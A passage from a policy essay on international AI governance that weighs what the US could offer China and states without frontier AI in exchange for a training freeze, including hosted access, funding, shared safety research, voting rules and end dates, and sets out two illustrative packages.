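| Money already paid | No | Only through what the recipient buys |
| Access to models it hosts | Yes, almost at once | Little, if it monitors use |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Not easily | Yes, without inspections |
| Downloadable models | No | Yes, if the models are dangerous |
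| Training methods | No | Yes, for anyone with enough compute |

Hosted access is safer than downloadable models largely because the provider can cut people off, but recipients hesitate to depend on it for the same reason. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the plan keeps finished frontier models closed because users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, and a secret project could use one to accelerate its own research.

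The fear of losing hosted access is reasonable. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems, including researchers and companies already using them. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) compares this with the American programme that offered other countries civil nuclear technology in the 1950s. Ahmad argues that the United States never really shared its nuclear expertise but "leased" it, keeping the right to end access.

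A second supplier would reduce the risk without spreading dangerous models. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) describes the G7 countries discussing whether to limit American models to "trusted partners" while China offered cheap or free ones. Countries can use this competition to get better terms, but a freeze negotiated by the two suppliers could end that competition. Poorer countries should therefore ask both to commit to providing access before the freeze begins. They should also ask to keep existing downloadable models, since nobody can recall them.

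Money is the least dangerous benefit to share and the easiest to deliver in advance. With poorer countries, the objection is therefore a reason to choose carefully what to share. It is much more serious in China's case, because China has enough compute and skilled researchers to turn shared methods into frontier models.

Safety research seems a natural exception, since each country benefits if the other's AI stays under control. The Carnegie Endowment favours limited exchanges about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends making these exchanges a regular process in which neither side trades concessions. That would protect them from disputes over other terms, but it means they cannot count for much as compensation.

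Even safety research can reveal secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust. LawAI goes further and proposes a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would be the best in the world, so that neither country would have to trust the other to share its latest model. The laboratory would remove much of the lead only if both governments kept their best researchers and chips in it.

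### Votes and end dates

Governments without frontier AI increasingly want a say in decisions about it. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not simply receive rules they had too little part in writing. ICT4Peace (2026) recommends paying for these countries' participation, which matters because a small foreign ministry may have nobody who can assess a technical proposal.

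Proposals from the leading country usually offer less. OpenAI has supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Forethought, which has studied designs for an international project to build advanced AI, would give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave daily control to the United States. That might be enough if those decisions included when to lift the limit.

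An AI freeze could adopt the ozone fund's rule and require separate majorities among frontier states and among the rest. This would stop the leader from buying one class's support and ignoring the other. But with only two frontier states, a majority of their class requires both to agree, and a critic of *AI 2040* doubts that either would let other countries break a tie between them.

A fixed term gives the trailing states another way to insist that the leader keep its promises, but it is useful only if it ends while they can still catch up. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled how an early lead in AI could become permanent as companies use their AI throughout the economy and reinvest the earnings. A freeze on new training would not stop this, because the leader could keep deploying its existing models. A ten-year term might therefore be too long for China, even if every limit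 ended on schedule.

Requiring both classes to renew the freeze would avoid repeating the mistake the non-nuclear states made in 1995. It would also let each class demand more money or better terms by threatening to end the freeze. That threat is more credible from China than from a poor country, which would be exposed to a new race without being able to take part. Poor countries need a remedy that does not make the world less safe.

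### An illustrative package for China

These terms combine a common ceiling with early American restraint and a short duration:

1. American frontier companies work at half speed for three months, and outside evaluators confirm it. Meanwhile both governments declare their data centres and prepare inspections.
2. Both countries then stop training models more capable than the best existing American ones. Each may use the same amount of compute for research, and neither may add to its stock of chips.
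3. After inspections have worked for a year, China may train models up to the American level.
4. Washington adds no new chip controls while China complies, but keeps the existing ones.
5. The limits end 18 months after the joint stop unless both governments renew them. A panel with equal numbers of testers from each country reports before they decide.

China would get a major concession before it gave anything up, and the freeze would not lock in its rank. It would still have fewer chips for its businesses and for any later race. The 18 months would be slightly shorter than the period that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, and the freeze on chips would stop the steady loss of warning time. But Gan also finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a decisive lead takes long enough to build, so the third term could undermine the rest.

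The United States would be more likely than China to refuse. It would have to give up part of its lead before China had accepted any limit, then keep most of its chips out of research. The third term would let China catch up while Chinese inspectors worked in American data centres. An American government that thought even a six-month lead could be decisive would have a sound reason to reject that term, beyond its wish to stay ahead.

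Dropping the third term would make the package easier for Washington to accept. China would stay behind for 18 months but would have equal research compute and a definite end date. It might accept this if it feared losing control of AI or falling further behind. It would probably refuse if it expected to overtake the United States within those 18 months.

### An illustrative package for states without frontier AI

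These countries need fewer rights to build and more protection against losing what they already use:

1. They keep existing downloadable models and may adapt them for local use.
2. American and Chinese companies both promise five years of hosted access at a capped price. They give a year's notice before cutting off a country, except in cases of serious misuse that an independent panel has confirmed.
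3. The frontier states pay $3 billion into a fund before the freeze starts. A committee with equal numbers from both classes spends it on compute, electricity and testing in local languages.
4. Recipients declare their large computing clusters and admit inspectors.
5. Nobody may raise the limit on training while the frontier states are behind on their payments. Raising it also requires a majority in each class.

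The fifth term gives the recipients a remedy that the non-nuclear states never had. If the frontier states stopped paying, the limit would stay unchanged, and poorer countries would not have to threaten a new race. The remedy would be weaker if the frontier states were content with the limit. It also could not stop either of them from leaving the agreement.

Most recipients would probably accept, but a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which can negotiate directly for large numbers of chips, might prefer its own deal with Washington and object to the inspections.

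The United States would again be the most likely to refuse, and money would be its least important reason. Ahmad reports that at the New Delhi summit in February, the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected multilateral governance in favour of bilateral deals. The package would let a majority of poorer countries delay the next generation of American models and would stop Washington from cutting off access quickly. China has said more about giving developing countries a voice and would find the fund and the access terms easier to accept, but it would also have reason to oppose a vote that could hold back its own companies.
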